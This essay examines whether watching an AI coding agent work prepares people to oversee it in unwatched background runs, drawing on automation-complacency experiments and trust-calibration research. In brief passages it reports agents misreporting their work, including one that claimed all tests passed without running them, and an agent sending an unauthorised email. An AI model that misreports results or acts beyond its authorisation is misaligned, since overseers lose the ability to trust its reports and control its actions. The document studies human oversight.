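# Does Watching an AI Agent Work Teach People to Oversee It When They Cannot Watch?

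## What watching could teach and what changes when the agent runs unseen

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, browsing or sending messages, to reach a goal a person gave it. In live watching, the user follows the agent's actions as they happen and can stop or correct it. In background execution, the agent works while the user does something else and sees only a result, a summary or a log afterwards. Many people begin with live watching and move to background execution once the agent seems dependable. Whether watching prepares them for background execution is a question about transfer, which means applying what a person learned in one situation to another.

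A hypothetical engineer at a small software firm gives a coding agent two tasks a day for five weeks and watches each run on her screen. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command, she gets a permission prompt, which is a request to approve that one action. After fifty runs, she has seen nothing go wrong. One evening she queues ten tasks, switches on auto-approve (the setting that lets an agent act without asking about each step) and goes home. In the morning she finds ten short reports of finished work. She keeps this up for thirty nights.

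Real users describe a similar path. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said their trust in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew as it had with Google Maps, which they used at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for their daily commute, assuming the app had considered every option. Usage records show a similar trend. Between February and August 2025, the longest unbroken chain of agent actions in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. New Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run entirely on auto-approve, and experienced users let more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Still, more than half of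 Anthropic's respondents, all employees of the company that sells the tool, said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

### What five weeks of watching might leave behind

Watching could give the engineer an estimate of how often the agent fails, a mental model of where it fails, or a habit of checking. She could acquire any one of these without the others.

The estimate may be only a feeling that the agent is "pretty reliable". It helps her decide whether to delegate, but not which of ten reports to open. For that she needs a mental model of how the agent behaves and where it fails. She might have learned, for example, that it handles unit tests well but gets time zones wrong. Some of this knowledge depends as much on her own expertise as on the hours she spent watching. A security engineer in Anthropic's interviews described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in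 the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior might suggest, and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

A user has the habit of checking if she regularly opens the changed files or runs the tests herself. Five weeks of approving harmless commands may build this habit or weaken it. Researchers call it monitoring decay when people check less, or catch a smaller share of failures, as time or trouble-free experience accumulates. Complacency, which psychologists have studied mostly in cockpit simulators, means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, and missing failures as a result.

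### Trust, calibration and the ironies of automation

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving work to the machine. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. The engineer may doubt the agent and still open none of the ten reports because she has a meeting at nine.

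Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user with poor resolution feels about equally sure of an agent that fails once in ten runs and one that fails once in a thousand. Specificity can be functional or temporal. When the engineer's trust has high functional specificity, it varies by function, so she trusts the agent with tests but not with databases. When it has high temporal specificity, it changes as the agent's capability changes, for instance after an update.

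A correct estimate of the agent's overall failure rate calibrates her trust only on average. She needs the mental model for functional specificity, which means trusting each of the agent's functions according to its reliability. People seem able to make such distinctions when they can see what a machine is doing. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

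Background execution removes most of that view, and Lee and See expect that trust "supplants supervision" when direct observation becomes impractical. They add that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In one finding from their review, which is close to the engineer's situation, trust that people had established face to face carried over to later contact by text alone. This is evidence that trust between people survives a move to a channel that carries less information. It doesn't show whether that trust stays accurate, which matters more to anyone running an agent overnight.

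Two decades earlier, Bainbridge (1983) had argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may add to the difficulties of the people who run it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the automatic system and steps in when it fails. But operators lose the skill of stepping in if they don't use it, and they develop knowledge of how a process behaves only through use and feedback. They also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also argued that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention,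 may need the greatest investment in operator training. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Fifty clean runs are the kind of conditions in which Bainbridge expected people to monitor poorly. Anthropic's staff worry about a similar problem, a "paradox of supervision": supervising Claude takes the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken. Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to coding agents, though. Her operators had to act on a running plant, often within minutes, and she thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. An engineer who reviews an agent's finished code in the morning has more time than those operators did, which is an advantage if she uses it and if any damage can wait to be fixed.

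### What background execution changes

The biggest change is in the evidence available to the engineer. During live watching, she sees commands, error messages and false starts. Afterwards, she has the agent's own report and, if she opens it, the trace, which records the agent's steps, reasoning text and screenshots. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a report covering every action would be as long as the log. But reports were nearly as thin in sessions that needed no human correction as in those that did, so she cannot treat a thin report as a warning. In one session, the agent reported that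 all tests passed, but the log showed only text searches through the test files and no test run. The study does not establish how common such claims are, because the language model that judged them agreed poorly with hand coding.

Thin evidence matters most when a failure is silent, meaning that it gives no outward sign and must be found by deliberate checking. A visible failure produces a sign, such as an error message or a failed test, that the user can still see the next morning. Even deliberate checking can miss a silent failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people working with agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. A user who depends on the report can make an omission error, which is failing to act on a problem because the automation did not report it, or a commission error, which is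 following wrong automated advice, such as a recommendation to release a faulty change.

Background execution also removes the chance to intervene, but that chance is limited even when the user watches live. Agents often work in short, unpredictable bursts that leave the user idle, a situation that *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) aims to design for. Even a user who is watching may react too slowly. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, watching and reacting failed to prevent an email that the students had not authorised, and nearly all of them regretted the delegation. For irreversible actions, the engineer may therefore lose less protection by going home than it seems, because watching did not protect her well.

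People also tend to delegate more tasks and harder ones at the same time. At Anthropic, new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of Claude Code work in the same six months of 2025, and design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Some engineers there keep several instances running all the time. At Ramp, a financial technology company, automations now start more agent sessions than people do, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with its engineers. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* cites earlier work in which the gap between what users intend and what agents understand widened as tasks grew more complex. Watching fifty small bug fixes would have given the engineer little chance to see that gap.

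The agent itself sometimes changes because the developer replaces its underlying model. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* advises teams to keep re-evaluating how much to trust and how much to verify, since the right balance shifts as models improve. If the new model fails less often and in different places, an engineer relying on what she knew about the old one will expect too many failures and look for them in the wrong files.

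### A worked example

The figures for the engineer and her agent in this example are illustrative, and no study supplied them. Suppose at first that she notices every failure, that runs are independent, and that each has the same chance p of failing. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

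p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied, and they warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. Eypasch (1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The shortcut is 3/n, which is close enough when n exceeds 30. For published series of keyhole operations with no major vascular injuries, it gave upper limits from 4 injuries per 1,000 operations to 12 per 100, depending on the size of the series.

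| Watched runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures in 300 background runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 42 |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 17 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 9 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 3 |

Even after the engineer has watched fifty clean runs, the agent could still fail in about 17 of the following month's 300 runs. To lower the bound to 1%, she would have to watch 299 clean runs, about as many as she hopes to leave unwatched that month.

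Seventeen is a pessimistic limit and a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution that 95% bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in further predictions. They prefer to start from everything already known about the risk. Someone who knew nothing and initially thought every failure rate equally likely should expect a rate of 1/52 after fifty clean runs, which is about 1.9%, or about six failures in 300. Good information about the agent's record on similar tasks could raise or lower that estimate.

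As a bound on all failures, 5.8% assumes that she notices every one. If the true failure rate were 4% and she caught one failure in three while watching, she would see failures in about 1.3% of runs (4% × 1/3). Fifty runs would then look clean to her about 51% of the time, compared with about 13% for an observer who caught every failure. The 5.8% bound therefore covers only the failures she would have noticed, and the bound on all failures is three times as high, about 17%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, advising readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were when a trial reports no harm.

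Once the agent runs in the background, let N be the number of runs, p the failure rate, r the share of runs she opens, and s the chance that opening a faulty run reveals its fault. If the faults are silent and she picks runs without regard to risk, she catches each one with probability r·s. The expected number of missed failures is:

N·p·(1 − r·s)

If 4% of 300 runs fail (N = 300, p = 0.04), there are 12 failures. She misses about 10.8 of them if she opens a quarter of all runs (r = 0.25) and spots the fault in 40% of the failed runs she opens (s = 0.4). If she opened every run and spotted faults at the same rate, she would still miss 7.2. A mental model helps her choose which runs to open. If the quarter she opens contains three quarters of the failures, she misses 8.4 without opening more runs.

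On the original figures, she catches 1.2 failures in 300 runs, an apparent failure rate of 0.4%, down from 1.3% while she watched. The agent will seem to her to fail about a third as often, although its true failure rate is still 4%. This is an example of Lee and See's loop, because the apparent improvement would tempt her to open even fewer runs.

### The conditions for transfer

For the weeks of watching to make the engineer a competent overseer of the nights, all of the following have to hold:

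1. The watched runs include failures of the kinds that matter later, and she notices them.
2. She draws the right lesson, well enough to predict what the agent will do on a task she has not seen it attempt.
3. She retains the lesson for weeks with little to refresh it.
4. The background tasks and the agent resemble the ones she watched, or she knows where they differ.
5. She goes on opening runs, and opens the risky ones, while other work competes for her attention.
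6. The material she opens contains a sign of the fault, and she reads it correctly.
7. She finds the fault while she can still undo or limit the damage.

Most of the research bears on one or two of these conditions. For example, an experiment may show that people learn where a machine fails, but not follow them through a month in which they have other work and little reason to look. A good result on one condition therefore doesn't establish transfer, while a clear failure on any of them is enough to prevent it in that setting.

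## Cockpit simulators and why people stop checking reliable automation

Psychologists have used simulated cockpits since the early 1990s to test whether people keep checking a machine while busy with other work. Like the engineer after she queues her ten tasks, participants did other jobs while the automation handled one, and no alarm sounded when the automation failed.

### Four gauges and two other jobs

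*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. In the first, 24 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. An automatic routine monitored four temperature and pressure gauges on the same screen.

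An early account of this experiment, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes how the gauges worked. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of them shifted away from its normal position. If the routine detected the fault, a red warning light came on and the routine corrected the fault in four seconds. If the routine missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared. This was close to a silent failure, since nothing drew attention to the gauges and the green light was misleading, but participants could still see the fault if they looked at the right gauge in time.

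For half the participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 (about 88%) or 9 of every 16 (about 56%, although later accounts give 52%). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone was told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but to remember that the automation was imperfect and catch whatever it missed.

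People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. The two groups had performed about equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand. With the automation, they did not differ clearly in the first ten minutes, but the gap was substantial after about twenty.

Combining these averages with the routine's own record gives a rough idea of how each pairing of person and machine performed:

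| Reliability of the routine | Malfunctions the routine caught | Share of the rest that people caught | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 88% | 33% | about 92% |
| Constant, low | 56% | 33% | about 71% |
| Alternating | 72% on average | 82% | about 95% |

The table uses 33% for both constant groups because their results did not differ significantly. A person supervising the better routine added only about four percentage points to the share of malfunctions the routine would have caught alone. The alternating routine was worse on average, but the person and the routine together missed fewer malfunctions.

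Surprisingly, people with the worse constant routine did no better than people with the good one, even though they had seven failures to catch every ten minutes instead of two. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence that the alternating group's advantage did not come from seeing more failures. But each constant group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) later found that people did catch more failures when reliability was lower, but even then they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand.

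The researchers had predicted that alternating reliability would help, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an attitude to a device on first meeting it, and the attitude becomes fixed if later encounters are all alike. This is less likely when the routine's reliability keeps changing. The engineer's fifty clean runs are much closer to the constant condition, and they lacked even the two failures every ten minutes that should have warned participants not to rely on the better routine.

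In the last twenty minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant-reliability group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating group. Something about the preceding hour and a half continued to affect their monitoring even with the automation off.

### Why competing work matters

In the second experiment, participants only monitored the gauges, without the joystick or fuel task. They caught nearly all the automation failures, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or alternating. This rules out the explanation that the faults were hard to see. It also suggests that, at least over a session of this length, people miss a reliable machine's failures only when they have other tasks to do as well.

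In the engineer's worked example, s was the chance that opening a faulty run reveals its fault. The equivalent chance for the gauges was close to 1, so a catch rate of 33% means that for about two failures in three, participants did not look at the right gauge within the ten seconds available, even though they had the skill to detect the fault. This is a problem for transfer, because someone can learn from live watching exactly what a failure looks like and still miss it once they have other work to do.

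Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the constant-automation and alternating groups on the joystick and fuel tasks. This complicates the natural explanation that people with constant automation moved their attention to other work, because the extra attention should have improved their performance on those tasks. Perhaps the measures were too coarse to detect a small gain among 24 people. Or perhaps glancing at the gauges took so little time that the alternating group could monitor well with almost no effect on their other tasks. If so, the constant group gave up a good deal of safety for very little benefit.

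A null result from a few years earlier fits the attentional explanation. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *Detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task with and without computer aiding*, looked for complacency in people watching simulated air traffic. An automated aid pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses but failed twice, once early and once late in a two-hour session. The researchers expected people with the aid to miss more conflicts than people without it, but found no convincing evidence of this. This is likely because watching the traffic was the only task, so participants kept looking for conflicts even though the aid usually pointed them out.

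The more recent *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) also found that people detect failures less well when their workload is high. Its 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A miss leaves the display unchanged, so people find it only if they are already checking, whereas a false alarm gives them something to look at. An agent that wrongly reports a problem is similarly more likely to get the engineer's attention than one that wrongly reports success.

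Removing the other work doesn't guarantee attention, though. In Casner and Schooler's study of pilots monitoring a flight, those left without interruptions began to daydream, according to UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works. When the researchers asked what they were thinking about, these pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time. Overall, pilots in the study missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor. The near-perfect monitoring in the 1993 experiment came from short sessions with a gauge malfunction about every 40 seconds. A person watching an agent through a long, uneventful task has much less to keep them alert.

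### Rare failures and better displays

Even the better routine in the 1993 experiment failed every five minutes, far too often to be acceptable in an aircraft. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once, either early or late in the session. People who were also doing other tasks were worse at detecting the failure than people who only had to monitor, and fewer people caught it when it came late. Everyone faced exactly one failure, so the number of failures can't explain the decline. People who faced a late failure had seen the automation work properly for longer, and may also have been more tired. Catch rates have also fallen over time among people testing Claude Code.

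If a failure comes early, the engineer is still attentive, so she may reasonably conclude that she is good at spotting failures. If the first serious failure comes after weeks of success, she is less attentive by then, and her early record is a poor guide to whether she will notice it.

People might also have missed failures because the gauges were away from the centre of the screen, where they were looking while they used the joystick. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (1997) by moving the gauges to the centre, but people still monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constant. This suggests that putting a summary or an activity panel in a more prominent place may not be enough to solve the problem of background execution.

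Explaining the automation's behaviour seems to help more. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the gauge experiment and gave some participants information about the circumstances that affected the automation's reliability, and those participants detected more failures. People can use such information to judge when checking is worthwhile, which a better position on the screen does not help them do. The information resembles the mental model that the engineer might acquire from watching, for example that the agent is likely to get time zones wrong, but the participants were given it and did not have to work it out themselves. The result therefore supports the value of a good mental model, but it does not show that people acquire one by watching.

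### When missing a failure is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the way researchers infer complacency. Someone with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure proves complacency only if the person checked less often than was optimal, given how often each thing goes wrong and how serious a miss would be. They add that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance).

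The objection has force for background agents, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose opening a run takes the engineer c minutes and a missed fault would cost her L minutes. On average, opening it saves her time only if:

p·s·L > c

Given the earlier figures of a 4% failure rate and a 40% chance of spotting the fault, a ten-minute inspection is worthwhile if a missed fault would waste more than about 10.4 hours. If the agent fails in only 1% of runs, the threshold rises to about 42 hours. An engineer who doesn't open a minor formatting change isn't complacent, even if the change later turns out to contain a mistake.

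But the calculation depends on p, which the engineer doesn't know. If she relies on the 1.3% of watched runs in which she saw a failure, she will open a run only when a missed fault would waste at least about 32 hours, and will skip many runs that were worth inspecting. This is a failure of calibration. Her choices would be optimal if her estimate were right, so she needs better evidence about how often the agent fails, and telling her to pay more attention would not correct the problem.

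Researchers have tried to answer the objection by measuring where people look. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of professional air traffic controllers using an aid that sometimes failed to warn of a conflict. They linked missed conflicts to fewer looks at the radar display. This is good evidence that the controllers were paying less attention to the raw information, but it doesn't show how much looking would have been enough.

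Two other studies measured people's checking against a standard. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated life-support system in which a decision aid diagnosed faults, and they knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants generally opened fewer readings than they needed before accepting the aid's advice. However, the standard was complete verification, and Moray and Inagaki could reply that this isn't always worth the time. The same experiment also tested whether exposure to failures in training helps.

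In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modelled the best way to divide attention in the flight simulation and found that it did not depend on how reliable the automation was. An uncorrected fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who wanted to catch every fault had to check at least every ten seconds, however rare failures were. Judged against this model, participants in earlier experiments whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored less efficiently than they should have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency, since a complacent person's monitoring should get worse.

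There is strong evidence that people with other work look less at reliable automation. The evidence that they look too little is mixed and depends on how much checking counts as enough. This distinction matters more for deciding what to do about missed failures than for predicting them. Better information might be enough if people check too little because they misjudge the failure rate. But if they know the rate and still don't look because they are busy, someone has to reduce their other work or set aside time for checking.

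### Practice and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that automation bias, the tendency to use automated advice in place of one's own checking, leads to both omission and commission errors, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. Both problems affected experts as well as novices.

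Their explanation is a feedback loop. A person's attitude to automation, the system's reliability and the demands of other work together determine how much attention the person gives the automated task. Giving it less attention usually has no bad consequences, because the automation usually works. The person takes this as confirmation that checking was unnecessary and checks even less next time. Noticing a failure can interrupt the loop, at least for a while, but an unnoticed failure reinforces it just as a success does.

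Unlike the loop that Lee and See described, this one does not require trust to grow, because attention can drift without any change in what the person believes. On the thirtieth night, the engineer could truthfully say that her agent fails about once in 25 runs and still not open any reports, because nothing has prompted her to. A survey of her trust in the agent would not detect this problem.

If the review is right, just watching more runs is unlikely to protect her. A hundred clean runs would tighten the statistical bound on the agent's failure rate, but they would also be a hundred times when checking turned out to be unnecessary. She also cannot assume that being a good programmer will make her check, though it should help her recognise a fault once she looks.

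Taking the task back for a while may help more than practice does. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) briefly returned the gauges to manual control in the middle of a session, and participants caught more failures once the automation resumed. The engineer's equivalent might be to occasionally do one of the agent's tasks herself. However, the study measured the benefit over minutes, and she would need it to last for days.

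### From the gauges to overnight runs

Participants in these simulations could check the gauges at any time with a glance of about a second, because the gauges were on the same screen as their other work. The engineer has to open a run, read the changes and perhaps run the tests again. If people fail to check when it takes a second, there is little reason to expect them to check more when it takes ten minutes. But she has more time to find failures. Participants had ten seconds to catch each one while doing other tasks, whereas she can set aside an hour in the morning to review only the agent's runs. That would bring her closer to the participants who only had to monitor the gauges, and who caught nearly every failure.

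They did so, however, because a displaced pointer is obvious to anyone who looks at it. Faults in code are often harder to see, and someone who reads a report with undivided attention still can't find a relevant action that it leaves out. The simulations also had no equivalent of a new kind of task or a changed agent. The pointers moved the same way throughout, so participants never had to predict where an unfamiliar failure might appear.

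The time scale also differs. Participants in the 1993 experiment practiced for ten minutes and then used the automation for two hours. They had no time to forget what a malfunction looked like, but their attention still declined within a single sitting. Over thirty nights, the engineer could lose both the habit of looking and some of her knowledge of what to look for.

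## Training experiments that compare watching, doing and seeing failures

More practice did not stop people in the cockpit simulators from neglecting the gauges, but some kinds of practice may prepare an overseer better than others. The engineer could have spent her five weeks doing the agent's tasks herself, or watching an agent that sometimes failed. Psychologists have compared both kinds of practice with plain watching, mostly by training students for a few hours or days and then testing how well they catch a machine's failures.

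### Controlling a system before monitoring it

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether people monitor a system better if they have first controlled it by hand. Their earlier *The Internal Model* describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighteen male students used a screen where a cursor followed a moving target. In the control condition they steered the cursor themselves, and in the monitoring condition they watched a simulated autopilot steer it. About five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, the cursor began to respond differently to steering, which made it harder to keep steady. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed. If they did not respond within six seconds, the system began to return to normal.

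To notice this fault, people needed a sense of how the cursor normally moved, whereas anyone who looked at a gauge could see a displaced pointer.

The experiment lasted six consecutive days. One group controlled the system for three days and then monitored it for three. A second group did the reverse, and a third monitored throughout. Each three-day period had one day of training followed by two days of testing.

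People detected the changes faster and more accurately when they were steering than when they were monitoring. After three days of steering, they also monitored better than people who were monitoring for the first time. Skill hardly transferred in the other direction. People who had monitored first did better than beginners on their first day of testing at the controls, but the advantage was gone the next day, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

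The group that only monitored most resembles the engineer. In its first three days it encountered about 150 failures in testing alone, with feedback after every trial, yet it did no better over the next three. The people who steered first therefore probably did not become better monitors just by getting used to the equipment.

Kessel and Wickens explained the result through what they called an internal model, which is close to the mental model described earlier. A person who steers can feel by hand how much correction the system needs, and can test a suspicion by moving the control and seeing what happens. The model they build this way remains useful when they stop steering and only monitor. In the 1982 paper, monitors who had steered before relied on different perceptual cues from those who had not, so steering seems to have changed what they looked for.

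The hand's role in this explanation is doubtful. According to Gawron's (2019) review, *Is Something Wrong?*, Kessel and Wickens later removed the joystick's resistance, which should have made changes harder to feel, and people detected failures just as well. This is mildly encouraging for programmers, who feel nothing in the hand when code goes wrong but can still learn from acting and seeing the consequences.

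Ephrath and Curry (1977), whose study Gawron also reviews, found that controlling by hand made detection worse. Fifteen professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft took longer to detect a failure in an axis they were flying by hand, and the only failures they missed altogether were in those axes. Gawron cites a plausible reconciliation by Rouse (1981), that controlling a system helps detection if doing so supplies useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them. The pilots were controlling and monitoring at the same time, so their results do not contradict the finding, based on six people per group, that earlier control helps later monitoring.

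Writing the code herself is the engineer's equivalent of steering. Approving permission prompts is closer to monitoring, because the agent chooses each action and she only accepts or refuses it. If she programmed for years before using an agent, she already has much of the experience that helped in this experiment. A colleague who learned the job mainly by delegating to agents lacks that experience, and Kessel and Wickens's results give little reason to expect that more watching would make up for it.

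Their monitors could still see the whole system moving, whereas she sees only a report in the morning. They also had little reason to look away, because the researchers tested the advantage of having steered earlier on trials with no second task. The result therefore shows that people can learn to recognise a failure, but not that they will look for one when they are busy.

### Experiencing missed alarms

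Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied checking more directly, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system regulates oxygen, pressure and other conditions by itself, but sometimes develops a fault such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers could log exactly what each person checked. Participants also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond quickly to an icon that appeared at random.

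In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 experiment with 24 participants, trainees who experienced rare failures of the aid later checked its advice more thoroughly than trainees who had not. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then examined a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm. The researchers told all 24 participants, one of whom they later excluded, that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they knew. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

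Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth and last.

| | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to catch the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
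| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give averages for all participants, because the groups did not differ significantly.

Experience helped a lot with the first missed alarm, although the percentages correspond to only 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The warning had little effect by comparison. Unlike the information that helped Bagheri and Jamieson's participants, it did not tell people when the aid was likely to fail. The engineer probably knows that her agent can make mistakes, but we have no reason to expect this general knowledge to make her check.

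By the second missed alarm, the people who had received only a warning had almost caught up with the others. They seem to have learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. They could do so because an uncorrected fault pushed the system further out of range, so even someone who overlooked it at first was likely to find out. But the engineer cannot learn from a silent fault in her code until it surfaces, which may take months.

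### Learning about one kind of failure

People who experienced missed alarms became more watchful while the aid was quiet, but no more sceptical of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues had found the reverse in a 2006 paper. People who encountered wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found no increase in their checking while the aid reported no fault. The paper appears to describe the same experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008.

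Bahner and colleagues concluded that people distinguish between an aid's functions and learn to check the one that has failed. Lee and See considered this functional specificity desirable, but it is so only if the other functions deserve trust. Most participants in the missed-alarm experiment discovered that the aid could overlook a fault, and minutes later accepted its wrong diagnosis of another.

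The evidence for such a sharp separation is limited. The experiment had 23 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect on how they treated diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also note that Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spread from one function of a system to others. How far it spreads may depend on whether people see the functions as connected. A user might reasonably think that an agent that fails to run tests is also unreliable when describing its changes, or might treat the two as separate.

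If lessons do stay specific, the engineer needs to see each important kind of failure while she is watching. This is a demanding requirement. Suppose again that her agent fails in 4% of runs, and that these failures divide evenly among four kinds: it breaks a feature, skips a test, misreports a result or changes a file it should have left alone. Each kind then occurs in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing a given kind at least once in fifty runs is:

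1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

Even if she recognised every failure, she would see fewer than two of the four kinds on average, and her chance of seeing all four would be only about 2%. Watching for longer would help slowly, and after 200 runs she would have about an 87% chance of having seen any given kind.

Bahner and colleagues therefore advise trainers to include failures of every important function. A software firm could give new users finished runs with known faults, including a false claim that all tests passed, and afterwards show them where the faults were. An afternoon of this training could cover more kinds of failure than months of ordinary watching. The Berlin experiments support the principle, but they did not involve coding agents.

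### An early failure followed by success

The 2008 experiments had too few participants to show whether the benefit lasts once the aid starts working properly again. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied this question with 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation*, and Manzey and colleagues published a fuller account of the same experiment two years later. The students practised diagnosing faults by hand and had to pass a test to take part. They then worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once they confirmed it.

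For half of the participants, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would finish. Each of the four groups had 22 people.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed the final wrong diagnosis: no earlier failure | Followed the final wrong diagnosis: one earlier failure |
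|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, one earlier failure cut the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%, a statistically significant difference. The number of correct diagnoses in between had no significant effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* had concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. This result suggests the narrower conclusion that experiencing a failure can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, although some still do.

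The separate rows show that almost all of the benefit came from people who met the final failure after only 5 correct diagnoses. After 20, the groups with and without an earlier failure differed by one person. This pattern may be chance, as the numbers are tiny, and the people without an earlier failure did better after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, which is hard to explain by growing complacency. Even so, these figures cannot establish that a lesson from one failure lasts through a long run of successes.

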